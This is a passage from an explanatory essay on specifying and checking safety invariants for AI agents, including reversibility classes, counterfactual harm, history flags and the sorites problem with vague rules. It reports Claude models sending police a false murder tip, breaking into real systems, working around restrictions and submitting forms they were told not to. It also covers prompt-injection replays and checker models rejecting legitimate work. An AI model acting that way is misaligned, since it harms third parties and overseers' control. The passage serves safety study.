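The simulated tools came with correct labels, which provide knowledge the utility lacks. Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that if the ratio is ρ, a run of n steps contains on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. That doesn't follow, because the ratio doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with one tool for reading and three for sending email has a ratio of 0.25, but it takes no such actions if it only reads.

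#### Searching for an inverse before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has a person write down which tools undo which others, and under what conditions, instead of giving each tool one label. Before the agent changes anything, a program searches these entries for a sequence that would undo the change, and scores each step. An exact inverse scores w, that person's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1. An inverse that depends on a condition scores w if the condition currently holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 give 0.855. Irreversible consumption and effects on outsiders score 0. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if this is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence.

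Kang and colleagues tried the method with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weakest models and fell for the two strongest. On retail tasks it fell for five of the six, by as much as 0.24, probably because the program blocked returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request.

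A further test casts doubt on the value of the search. Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses in a test of one model on airline tasks. The airline entries contain none, so the program blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, against 0.080 for the full method in the same series of tests, so blocking nearly all changes worked about as well as searching for a way to undo them. Reward does not measure prevented harm, and Kang and colleagues state that a sequence the program finds is a hypothesis, not proof that recovery would succeed.

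Scoring a sequence by its weakest step also ignores how risk accumulates across steps. If the scores were independent probabilities that each undo works, a sequence of six steps at 0.81 would pass the threshold, but all six undos would work only about 28 per cent of the time.

### Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 17 November 2026) presents the most detailed scheme so far. It defines five classes for a call that succeeds as requested, from the point of view of a named principal, the actor whose authority and means of recovery count.

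| Class | Criterion | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
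| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded it in full, the principal can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first requirement. An unclassified action counts as R4.

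#### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put the 333 tools that change nothing in R0. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

The protocol already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them with the new labels, and the two differed for 118. The marks cannot express compensation, so they could never produce R2. For 61 of these tools, the difference changes whether the agent has to ask for approval. Under the developers' marks, the agent could use 20 tools without the approval that the new labels require, and would have to ask before using 41 that need no approval under the new labels.

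These figures measure disagreement, not error, because the new labels are drafts the researchers made with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were stricter in 67 and more lenient in 6. Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI system's proposals, so this is not an independent check. Still, only one of the 31 tools labelled "restorable" kept that label. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery, the parameters that a bare label leaves out.

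#### The replay of recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi applied a gate based on the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks, one of which includes attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The gate would have paused for approval before that action in all 29. A simpler rule that separates only reading from writing would have paused in 18.

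All 11 extra cases come from counting a web page fetch as a possible disclosure once the agent has read data, since the request itself may carry data out. Classing web pages as ordinary reading brought the count back to 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate required approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for the simpler rule. Nobody reran the agents, so the replay does not show what they would have done after a pause, or whether a busy person would have refused approval.

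#### When undoing destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an action restores the earlier state. In Git, which keeps the history of a project's files, the command that withdraws a saved version normally worked. During a merge of two lines of work, however, it restored the files but lost the markers that record the merge. In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a newly created table sometimes left an empty internal table behind. Whether that matters depends on how closely the restored state must match the earlier one.

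Other failures were more serious. In all four versions of the test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work. In SQLite, deleting the agent's table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted a row that someone had since added. In Git, the undo command removed a colleague's later version from the top of the history and kept the agent's.

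In the first two of these cases, the actor caused the damage by returning to the earlier state. The starting-state baseline fails in the same way in the sushi test. A better target is the state that would exist if the agent had not acted and everybody else had. For the file, a method that merges the two sets of changes achieved this when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

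The tests used invented files and cases that the researchers chose, and later changes always came one at a time, so the results show that these failures occur but not how common they are. The tests also show that closing a browser tab has no single reversibility class, because what can be recovered depends on the browser and the type of text field. When a closed tab was reopened, unsaved text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of them.

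### The six steps of the migration

Applied to the migration, with the agent as principal, the criteria give these results.

| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the database | R1 or R4 | The agent can delete the copy, but if an outside company can read it, the step is a disclosure |
| 2. Start the new servers | R2 | The agent can shut them down, but the utility still pays for the hours used |
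| 3. Replace the credentials | R3 | The step changes access, and a locked-out engineer needs another person's help |
| 4. Switch control of the pumps | R3 | The step affects availability and physical equipment |
| 5. Email customers | R4 | The step delivers content to outsiders |
| 6. Delete the old database | R1 or R4 | The agent can restore the data only if a complete, sound copy exists that it has the authority to write back |

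Steps 5 and 6 can both be irreversible, for opposite reasons. Step 6 deletes information from a place the utility controls, so saving a copy elsewhere in advance can move the step from R4 to R1. Step 5 sends information to customers, and a backup can't undo that because the utility doesn't control their inboxes or memories. Backups also add a risk of disclosure, since each extra copy of the database could leak.

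Zhai and colleagues would class step 5 differently, since their example of a compensable action is an email followed by a correction. The two schemes use the same facts but differ in which outcomes they treat as equivalent. A correction may be enough if the aim is for customers to end up with the right emergency number, but nothing can compensate for the step if the aim is that nobody ever saw the wrong one. Waghmare and Sufi do not let a deployment lower the class of a disclosure at all, which avoids this disagreement but treats a harmless notice like a leaked password.

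Whether the deletion in step 6 can be undone depends on whether the backup is intact, which has been hidden since step 1. A classifier can require confirmation that a copy exists, and the copying log would supply it even if the backup were corrupt. The classifier would then label the deletion R1 although it is permanent. Waghmare and Sufi state that their classifier cannot prove that a saved state is complete.

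The labels also change as the plan proceeds. An hour after step 4, the utility can return control of the pumps to the old servers and lose almost nothing. After a week, the new database holds a week of meter readings missing from the old one, and going back would erase them unless somebody merges the two, as with the colleague's paragraph. After step 6, there may be no old system to return to. "The utility can restore the old service within an hour, without losing readings" is a proper state predicate, but waiting can make it false, and the last step is meant to make it false.

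The utility wants that last step, and it wants its customers to know about the move. Step 5 is in R4 on every run of the plan, even when nothing goes wrong, so a condition that forbade all irreversible change would forbid the migration. Whether the email is acceptable depends on whether it does harm.

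## Harm, and the words "so far"

If step 5 emails customers a wrong emergency number and somebody relies on it, the email does harm, but the utility's servers and data might not show it afterwards. To make "no irreversible harm so far" true or false of each state, the utility has to add a record of past events to the state and decide which events count as harm.

### A flag that never turns off

A history variable is a quantity that a modeller adds to the state to store a fact about earlier steps. It has no effect on how the system behaves. For this sentence a single flag F is enough. It starts off and follows one rule:

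F is on after a step if it was on before the step or if the step did irreversible harm.

Two runs that differ only in whether a street flooded on the way now end in different states. "No irreversible harm so far" becomes the state predicate "F is off". The modeller sets F to off at the start, so harm done before the plan began does not count.

The flag also simplifies risk calculations. Once F turns on, it stays on, so the probability that it is off at step 100 equals the probability that none of the first 100 steps did harm. A threshold on that probability at the final step therefore limits the risk of harm over the whole mission.

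But even with F added to the model, a program that reads the logs can only estimate it, because F is part of the hidden state.

### Why the flag turns on too late

Suppose the copy made in step 1 is sound except for one table, which lists 300 customers whom the utility overcharged. The utility must refund them on Friday. The customers do not know about the overcharge, and nobody can reconstruct the list. On Monday the agent carries out step 6 and deletes the old database, which held the only good copy of that table.

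The lost data could count as harm to the utility, but suppose only losses to customers count. No refund is due on Monday evening, so no customer has lost anything and F is off. On Friday the refunds fail and F turns on, although nobody has done anything since Monday except wait.

"F is off" is therefore not inductive, because it holds on Monday evening but the passing of time then leads to a state where it fails. In Bradley's example with two numbers, the state that blocked the proof was unreachable, so an extra fact could rule it out and complete the proof. The state on Monday evening is reachable, so no extra fact will help, and the checker has to refuse the deletion. A checker that tests each step against F allows the deletion, since F is off before and after it. F turns on only when Friday arrives, which the checker cannot prevent.

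Step checks need a stronger predicate: no harm has occurred and none is now unavoidable. A program can compute the states that satisfy it by starting with G₀, the states in which F is off, and removing states in rounds:

Gₖ₊₁ = the states in Gₖ where some act leads only to states in Gₖ, whatever the response

In a finite model, the rounds eventually stop removing states, and the remaining states form a set G. Every state in G has at least one act that stays in G, so a checker that permits only such acts always has one to permit. Monday evening is not in G, so the checker no longer permits the deletion.

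Sometimes waiting is the act to refuse. Suppose a specialist could recover the deleted files until Wednesday, when new data will overwrite the disks. The harm can then still be avoided on Monday evening, and waiting past Wednesday is the step that leaves G. Staff who wait for a sign of trouble will see none before Friday. As with the stop box and its 1,000 codes, a harm is avoidable in a useful sense only if the people involved can identify the act that avoids it. The plan could call the specialist in every case, or test the refund table while recovery is still possible.

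### No harm, none detected, none in progress

In conversation, "no irreversible harm so far" can mean any of three things, and they come apart within a few weeks of the deletion.

| Moment | No harm has occurred | Nobody has detected harm | No harm is in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the deletion | True | True | True |
| Monday evening | True | True | False |
| Saturday, after the refunds failed | False | True | True |
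| A month later, after an audit | False | False | True |

The three are not interchangeable. The first is the flag. The second is a predicate on observations, and the only one a program can read directly from the record. The third can become true again once the damage is complete, so the fact that nothing is going wrong now is little evidence of what happened last week. Some harm in progress can also still be avoided. For example, water may be rising towards a street while somebody can still start a pump.

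The gap between the first two readings depends on how long people take to notice. Suppose an agent does irreversible harm once in every 1,000 tasks, completes 500 tasks a day, and each harm comes to light after 60 days. By day 60 the expected number of harms is

500 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 30

and the incident log is still empty, so a flag that follows the log reads "off". If the harms are independent, the probability that the true flag is off by then is less than one in ten trillion. It fell below one half on the second day, after 693 tasks. From day 60 onwards old harms surface about as fast as new ones occur, and the number still unseen stays near 30.

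The expected number of unseen harms depends only on the product of the harm rate and the delay before people notice. To keep that number at 0.01 with a 60-day delay, the agent could do harm only once in three million tasks. If people noticed within an hour, once in about 2,100 tasks would be enough. Bollig's result on delayed detection also applies. Overseers who are sure to learn of every harm within 60 days can know on any given day only that none had occurred up to 60 days earlier.

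### A false murder tip

Delays of this length happen. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything, or submitting "anything destructive". They "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

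Late in the evening of 18 July, the model reached a page about a real unsolved murder on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips. It filled in the form as a witness, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

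Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. The tip entered the police records, but a filter sent the notification email to spam and no officer read it. Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving scenarios it considered lower-risk until last. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and stopped the test that day. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Officers then found the tip in their records and the email still in spam. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had told the police as soon as its technical review was complete.

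The case became public on 9 October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes models running commands on a server through a software flaw and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the police tip poorly, since no instruction forbade the submission. Anthropic says of the tip specifically that the model seemed only to be producing example content, but the form received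 the same words whatever the model was doing.

For 72 days, "nobody has detected harm" was true. For the next nine days, Anthropic had detected harm but the police department had not, so this reading also has to specify an observer. The sensors had worked, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs since July. The delay came from the order in which people searched the records.

The same thing happened with a more serious group of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts and that a fourth incident, from January, came to light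 only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

A related test shows why a flag may turn on unexpectedly. Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Novaknown reports that in several cases the model submitted the form because it expected a confirmation page that did not exist. Whether pressing the button was irreversible depended on what came next, which the model had not yet seen.

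It is less clear whether the harm flag should have turned on at all on 18 July. The model made a false statement to the police about a murder, but nobody read it, so it took up no detective's time, and the victim's family did not hear of it until the danger had passed.

### What harm adds to change

Irreversibility depends on how the present state compares with an earlier one, while harm depends on how well someone fares compared with how well they would have fared, or were entitled to fare, in some other case. A definition of harm therefore needs a baseline, as the penalties for side effects did, as well as a person and a measure of that person's welfare.

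Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the agent's action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. For an action a in circumstances x with outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ Pr(ā would have led to y′ | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is the default action, U measures the person's welfare, and the sum runs over the outcomes y′ that the default might have had. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default.

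Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, so its harm is zero. Half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10.

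Outcome records cannot reveal this difference. Two patients may both die after Treatment 2 and have identical records, although only one would have recovered untreated. No rule that uses only actions and outcomes can set the flag correctly for both. Richens and colleagues prove a related result about objectives that an agent can evaluate from circumstances, actions and outcomes alone. Under mild assumptions, for every such objective there is some change in the environment after which pursuing it leads to needless harm, even if the agent retrains. Avoiding harm reliably requires a causal model to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and that model may be wrong.

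Using a dose-response model taken from trials of an antipsychotic drug, Richens and colleagues found that a dose below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90 per cent and reduce the improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

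1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The analyst changes the action in the model, may hold some other facts fixed at their actual values, and checks whether the outcome changes.

#### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose the second copy of the agent is running one minute behind the first, with the same instructions, and the first copy deletes the only good database. Under the simplest test of harm, an action is harmful only if the customers would have been better off without it. By this test, neither copy did any harm, even though the data are gone. The first copy did none because the second would have deleted the database a minute later anyway, and the second did none because it found nothing to delete.

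Beckers and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, in which a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. Their definition handles both cases. In the actual run, the second copy deleted no data. If we hold that fact fixed, the database would have survived had the first copy left it alone, so the first copy caused the loss.

The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm here. Their second version, meant for such cases, counts only the effects along chosen causal paths. If the analyst ignores the first deletion's effect on what the second copy does, this version gives the full harm. Beckers and colleagues object that no rule determines which paths to choose, so a modeller can tailor the answer. Richens and colleagues in effect reply with two stories that share one causal model. In one, a thief takes a dollar from a man when a better thief was about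 to take two from him. In the other, somebody shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Most people see harm only in the first, so Richens and colleagues conclude that the analyst must choose between direct and total harm case by case. A checker that runs without an analyst would need this choice in its specification.

Sometimes every option does some damage. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence and injures its passenger to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more. Their two conditions count both options as harm, so an invariant that forbade harm would leave the car no permitted move. They also define strict harm, which further requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. Hitting the fence is harm but not strict harm. The passenger disagrees because he believes he could have avoided both collisions if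 the car had alerted him. Adding that third option to the model makes hitting the fence a strict harm, so the result depends on which options the modeller includes.

#### A benefit withheld

Someone who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs and then keeps them has made the friend no worse off than before. Under both definitions, this is not harm if the default is that the friend has no clubs, but it is harm if the friend has already paid for them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a waiter who receives no tip, who is harmed where tips are the norm, as in the United States, but not where nobody expects one.

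Whether the 300 missed refunds count as harm depends on this choice. The customers were harmed on Friday because they didn't receive money the utility owed them, even though nobody took any from them. If the utility had only planned a goodwill discount and lost the list, a flag with the default "no discount" would stay off.

Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, an agent that takes the default action never counts as doing harm. A definition based on a default level of welfare avoids this weakness. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard drug, which causes a rare and severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Similarly, if a utility adopted the agent's migration plan as its standard procedure, following the plan would count as harmless. Richens and colleagues object that Beckers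 and colleagues' definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too slow to compute except in small models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable, but expect the models needed in practice to be small.

The two groups also calculate different rates of harm from the same facts. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, while Richens and colleagues put the figures at zero and 10 per cent. The 16 per cent matches the share of patients who die after Treatment 1 but whom Treatment 2 would have cured (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8). A specification that capped harm at 5 per cent would permit Treatment 1 under the definition used by Richens and colleagues but forbid it under the other.

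On either account, the false tip in Philadelphia probably harmed nobody, because no person's welfare changed, but that depended on a spam filter. Richens and colleagues distinguish the harm an action did, given its outcome, from the harm to expect before taking it. The flag records the harm done. A checker that decides whether to let a model submit a form needs the expected harm, which was above zero on 18 July.

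#### Small harms to many people

Suppose the email in step 5 contains a broken link, and each of the utility's 200,000 customers wastes a minute on it. A flag that turns on at any loss would turn on here and in almost every other plan. If the flag instead ignores losses under ten minutes per person, it stays off, and would stay off even if 200 million customers each lost a minute. Adding up the losses of the 200,000 customers gives more than 3,300 hours.

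Beckers and colleagues measure the harm to one person as the gap between the actual outcome and the lower of the default and the better alternative. They show that simply adding these amounts across people can mislead, because it treats one person's unit of harm as equal to another's. Adding them also treats a policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random like one that harms 1,000 people from a single poor minority.

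Harms are also difficult to compare when they are uncertain. For example, one policy might be certain to harm a particular customer, while another gives each of the 200,000 customers a 1 in 200,000 chance of the same harm. The expected harm is one unit in both cases, yet people judge the policies differently. One proposal is to weight the probabilities as people do before adding them. But Beckers and colleagues note that people sometimes ignore small probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them. The second policy would count as harmless if the weighting rounded 1 in 200,000 down to zero, but as twice as bad as the first if it doubled that probability.

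Once the utility has chosen a measure of harm, the history variable can hold a running total instead of a flag. The total never falls, because benefits to some customers do not cancel harm to others. A limit on the total also catches a hundred small losses that would each pass a limit on single steps. But the total has the same defect as the flag if it counts harm only when the harm occurs. The checker has to count harm at the step that makes it unavoidable, so the 300 lost refunds belong in Monday's total.

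## Predicates written in ordinary language

The utility could avoid formally defining harm and halting by leaving both sentences in plain English and asking a person or a language model to judge each step against them. Organisations already do much of their work this way. For example, a manager who tells staff not to endanger customers rarely defines "endanger".

A rule written in ordinary language covers cases that nobody listed. The instructions for Anthropic's web test did not mention false witness statements, and the model sent one to the police. A rule such as "do no harm" would at least have raised the question of whether to send it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares written rules for AI with legislation and notes that lawmakers often choose broad wording because it adapts to changing circumstances. Broad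 wording also makes agreement easier, since each side can have its own preferred meaning in mind.

Overseers can also read a rule written in ordinary language. In the questions and answers below his 2022 draft, davidad raised the objection that nobody has a ready formal statement of what they want. People would therefore have to check any such statement informally, which they do badly even when it is only a few hundred lines long, so they could instead apply their informal judgement directly to the plan. He replied that informal judgement is buggy and inconsistent, since people disagree with each other, with themselves, and across situations that should be equivalent. He thought societies have reduced bad outcomes largely by drawing increasingly formal lines, namely laws. He hoped code review would help people check long formal statements, since at least three people have reviewed each of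 Google's several billion lines of code.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that a better test would settle from those that no inquiry could settle. For example, timing a halt with a stopwatch does not settle how long it can take before the overseers no longer count as able to halt the system.

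A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and a speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which one they meant. Vagueness is harder to remove, because someone who announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen has given the word a new meaning.

Open texture is the possibility that a seemingly clear term will turn out to be unclear in a case the rule's drafters never considered. Friedrich Waismann, the philosopher who introduced the idea, thought of it as something like the possibility of vagueness. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2023) treats open texture as part of the nature of a concept, which suggests that careful drafting can reduce it but not remove it.

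| | "Overseers can still halt the system" | "No irreversible harm so far" |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | A halt within a second counts and one after a month does not, but no particular second marks the change | A minute without water is not a harm and a month is, with no exact boundary between them |
| Ambiguity | Each overseer can halt it alone, or all of them can if they act together | Nobody can undo the event, or nobody can repair the damage it did |
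| Open texture | The agent has trained another model on its own records, and that model carries on the same work after the agent stops | A language model has learned customers' addresses from the database, and someone then deletes the database |

Lawyers have long dealt with such cases. Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* recounts a 1958 debate about a fictional rule that bans vehicles from a park. H.L.A. Hart argued that such a rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Lon Fuller replied that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself.

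The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a real dispute of this kind, *Garner v Burr* (1951). A man fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it along a road, where the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, because one aim of the law was to protect road surfaces. A judge of the migration would face the same choice between wording and purpose if a step left the stop command working but taught staff never to use it.

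### How small steps defeat a vague invariant

Suppose the utility follows the migration with a longer plan of 200 steps, each of which hands a little more work to the agent. The overseers can safely halt the agent only if staff can run the pumps by hand. At the start 1,000 people know how, and each step reduces their number by 0.5 per cent. A judge who checks one step at a time could reason as follows:

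1. With 1,000 trained people, the staff can run the pumps by hand.
2. If the staff can run the pumps by hand before a step, they still can after it, because losing one trained person in 200 never makes the difference.
3. Therefore the staff can run the pumps by hand after every step.

The number of trained people after 200 steps is

1,000 × 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 367

or about 37 per cent of the original number. If covering every pumping station around the clock takes something like 500 people, the conclusion is plainly false.

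This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In its classic version, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), the argument needs an ordered series of cases in which neighbours differ only slightly, and the term must apply to the first case but not the last. Philosophers call a term tolerant if such small differences never seem to change whether it applies.

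A predicate is inductive if it holds at the start and every step preserves it. The first two lines of the judge's argument match these two conditions. When a predicate is precise, a checker can refute a false claim that every step preserves it by producing a step that breaks it. But nobody can point to the step at which the staff lost the ability if the predicate is tolerant, and an auditor who read all 200 approvals afterwards might find each of them reasonable.

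Vagueness does much less damage when someone judges the whole plan. A manager asked whether 367 people can do work that needs about 500 will immediately say no. The trouble comes from looking only at single steps, which is also how induction saves effort.

A stricter judge would not solve the problem, because the argument also works in reverse. One trained person cannot run the pumps, and adding one more never turns a group that cannot run them into one that can, so 1,000 people cannot run them either. The second premise can therefore be used to prove both that the staff can run the pumps and that they cannot.

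The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness cites the logician George Boolos, who observed that such a premise also implies absurd leaps, in this case that if 1,000 people can run the pumps, so can 367. Overseers can therefore test a judge by presenting the same plan as 200 steps, as 20 groups of ten steps, and as a single change. If the judge approves every step but rejects the single change, its approvals of the steps are no evidence that the plan is safe.

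A judge who goes through the steps in order will probably object eventually. The philosopher Diana Raffman argues that when people in this position change their answer, they also change their minds about some of the cases they have just accepted. A judge who refuses step 140 might then decide that the staff had already lost the ability by step 130. By then the utility has carried out ten steps that the judge would now refuse, and the lost skills may take years to rebuild.

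### Replies to the sorites argument

#### A sharp cut-off

Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If they are right, the second premise is false at one particular step, but a checker cannot reject that step because nobody can identify it.

The utility can instead choose a boundary, such as 500 trained people. The 139th step would reduce the number from about 501 to 498, so the checker refuses it. This makes the induction valid, but 499 people are hardly less capable than 500, and the utility has replaced the original question with a simpler one. A plan may also use up the whole margin and leave the utility with 501 people permanently.

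If the overseers cannot agree on a cut-off, they may still agree that any cut-off between 400 and 700 would be reasonable. Supervaluationists count a vague statement as true only if it is true under every reasonable way of making it precise. A checker that follows this rule refuses the 72nd step, which would take the number below 700. The rule is cautious for the same reason as the requirement that a predicate be true in every state the evidence leaves open. The range of reasonable cut-offs has no sharp ends either, which is called higher-order vagueness, but a checker can apply the rule once somebody has written the range down.

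#### Degrees of truth

Another reply lets statements be partly true. Suppose that "the staff can run the pumps by hand" is true to degree 1 with 1,000 trained people, 0.9 with 900, and so on. In a standard logic of this type, "if A then B" is fully true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between them. The claim that a step preserves the condition is then at least 0.995 true for every step, but the condition is only 0.37 true after the last one. On this account, the second premise is so persuasive because it is almost true at every step, even though the small errors accumulate.

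A checker can still draw the wrong conclusion from these numbers. In many-valued logic, a statement whose parts are joined by "and" is usually only as true as its least true part. "Every one of the 200 steps preserved the condition" is therefore 0.995 true, even though the condition has mostly disappeared by the last step. The weakest-step score of Kang and colleagues has the same problem.

To avoid this, the checker has to track the degree to which the condition holds and reject any plan that would let it fall below a minimum. But a minimum of 0.5 means 500 people, so the sharp cut-off returns. Someone also has to justify the scale, and it is not obvious whether ten people who can each run one station should score higher or lower than two who can run all ten.

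#### A limit on change since the start

The utility can also compare each state with the starting state instead of the previous one. If the number of trained people must stay at or above 90 per cent of its starting value, the checker refuses the 22nd step. The overseers only have to agree on how much loss they will accept, not on how many people the work requires. The state must record the starting number, much as it needed a flag for past harm.

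A safety invariant can also be checked in ordinary language. At each step, a judge can ask whether the overseers are noticeably less able to halt the system than on the day the plan began. Because "noticeably" is vague, it is uncertain exactly when the judge would refuse a step, but the cumulative loss cannot grow much beyond what the judge would notice. A comparison in ordinary language also covers kinds of loss that nobody thought to count.

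The limit does not show that the starting state was safe. It also counts changes that the plan did not cause, such as ordinary retirements. Relative reachability has the same problem when its baseline is the starting state. The protection disappears if each new plan resets the baseline. Ten successive plans that each lose 10 per cent leave 35 per cent of the trained staff, so the utility has to keep one dated baseline across plans.

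### How consistently judges apply written policies

The sorites argument assumes a judge who sees each step correctly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how well people and models judge real agent actions against a written policy. The study simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, whose policies specify when an agent may change a booking or an order. Two AI agents handled 90 tasks repeatedly, producing 2,160 episodes.

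Two people independently labelled 120 of the episodes. On whether the agent had complied with the policy, they agreed 65 per cent of the time. They then met and settled on a narrower criterion, under which only the final state had to comply and mistakes corrected along the way did not count. When they judged the episodes again, agreement rose to 74 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was still only 0.31. The new wording had made both people answer "compliant" more often, so they would have agreed more often by chance. One of them was Im and the other a colleague, so two strangers might have agreed even less. (Unstated assumptions also explained much of the disagreement over labels in Reversibility Classes.)

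The main model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 per cent of episodes. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a correct answer, on only 56.2 per cent. Nearly all its errors were approvals. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

Human labellers confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change. Im gave these and the other labelled episodes to three models, with and without the policy text.

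| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule without a model | 0 | 2 |

The two older models were lenient with or without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, became so strict with the policy that it rejected most of the correct episodes. The simple rule checks only whether the agent made a change in tasks that called for one and made none in the others. Somebody must record in advance which tasks call for a change, and the rule does not check whether an expected change had the right content. On policy compliance itself, the four methods that Im compared on all the episodes matched the human labels no better than a rule that labels every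 episode "compliant".

Im also used a model to check each change before the agent made it, as the utility is considering doing. Without such checks, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1 per cent of episodes, and no version of the checks reduced this significantly. In one case the checking model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because its input contained no proof that the order was still pending. The proof began at character 950 of a record that the software had cut off at character 800.

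#### Narrower questions

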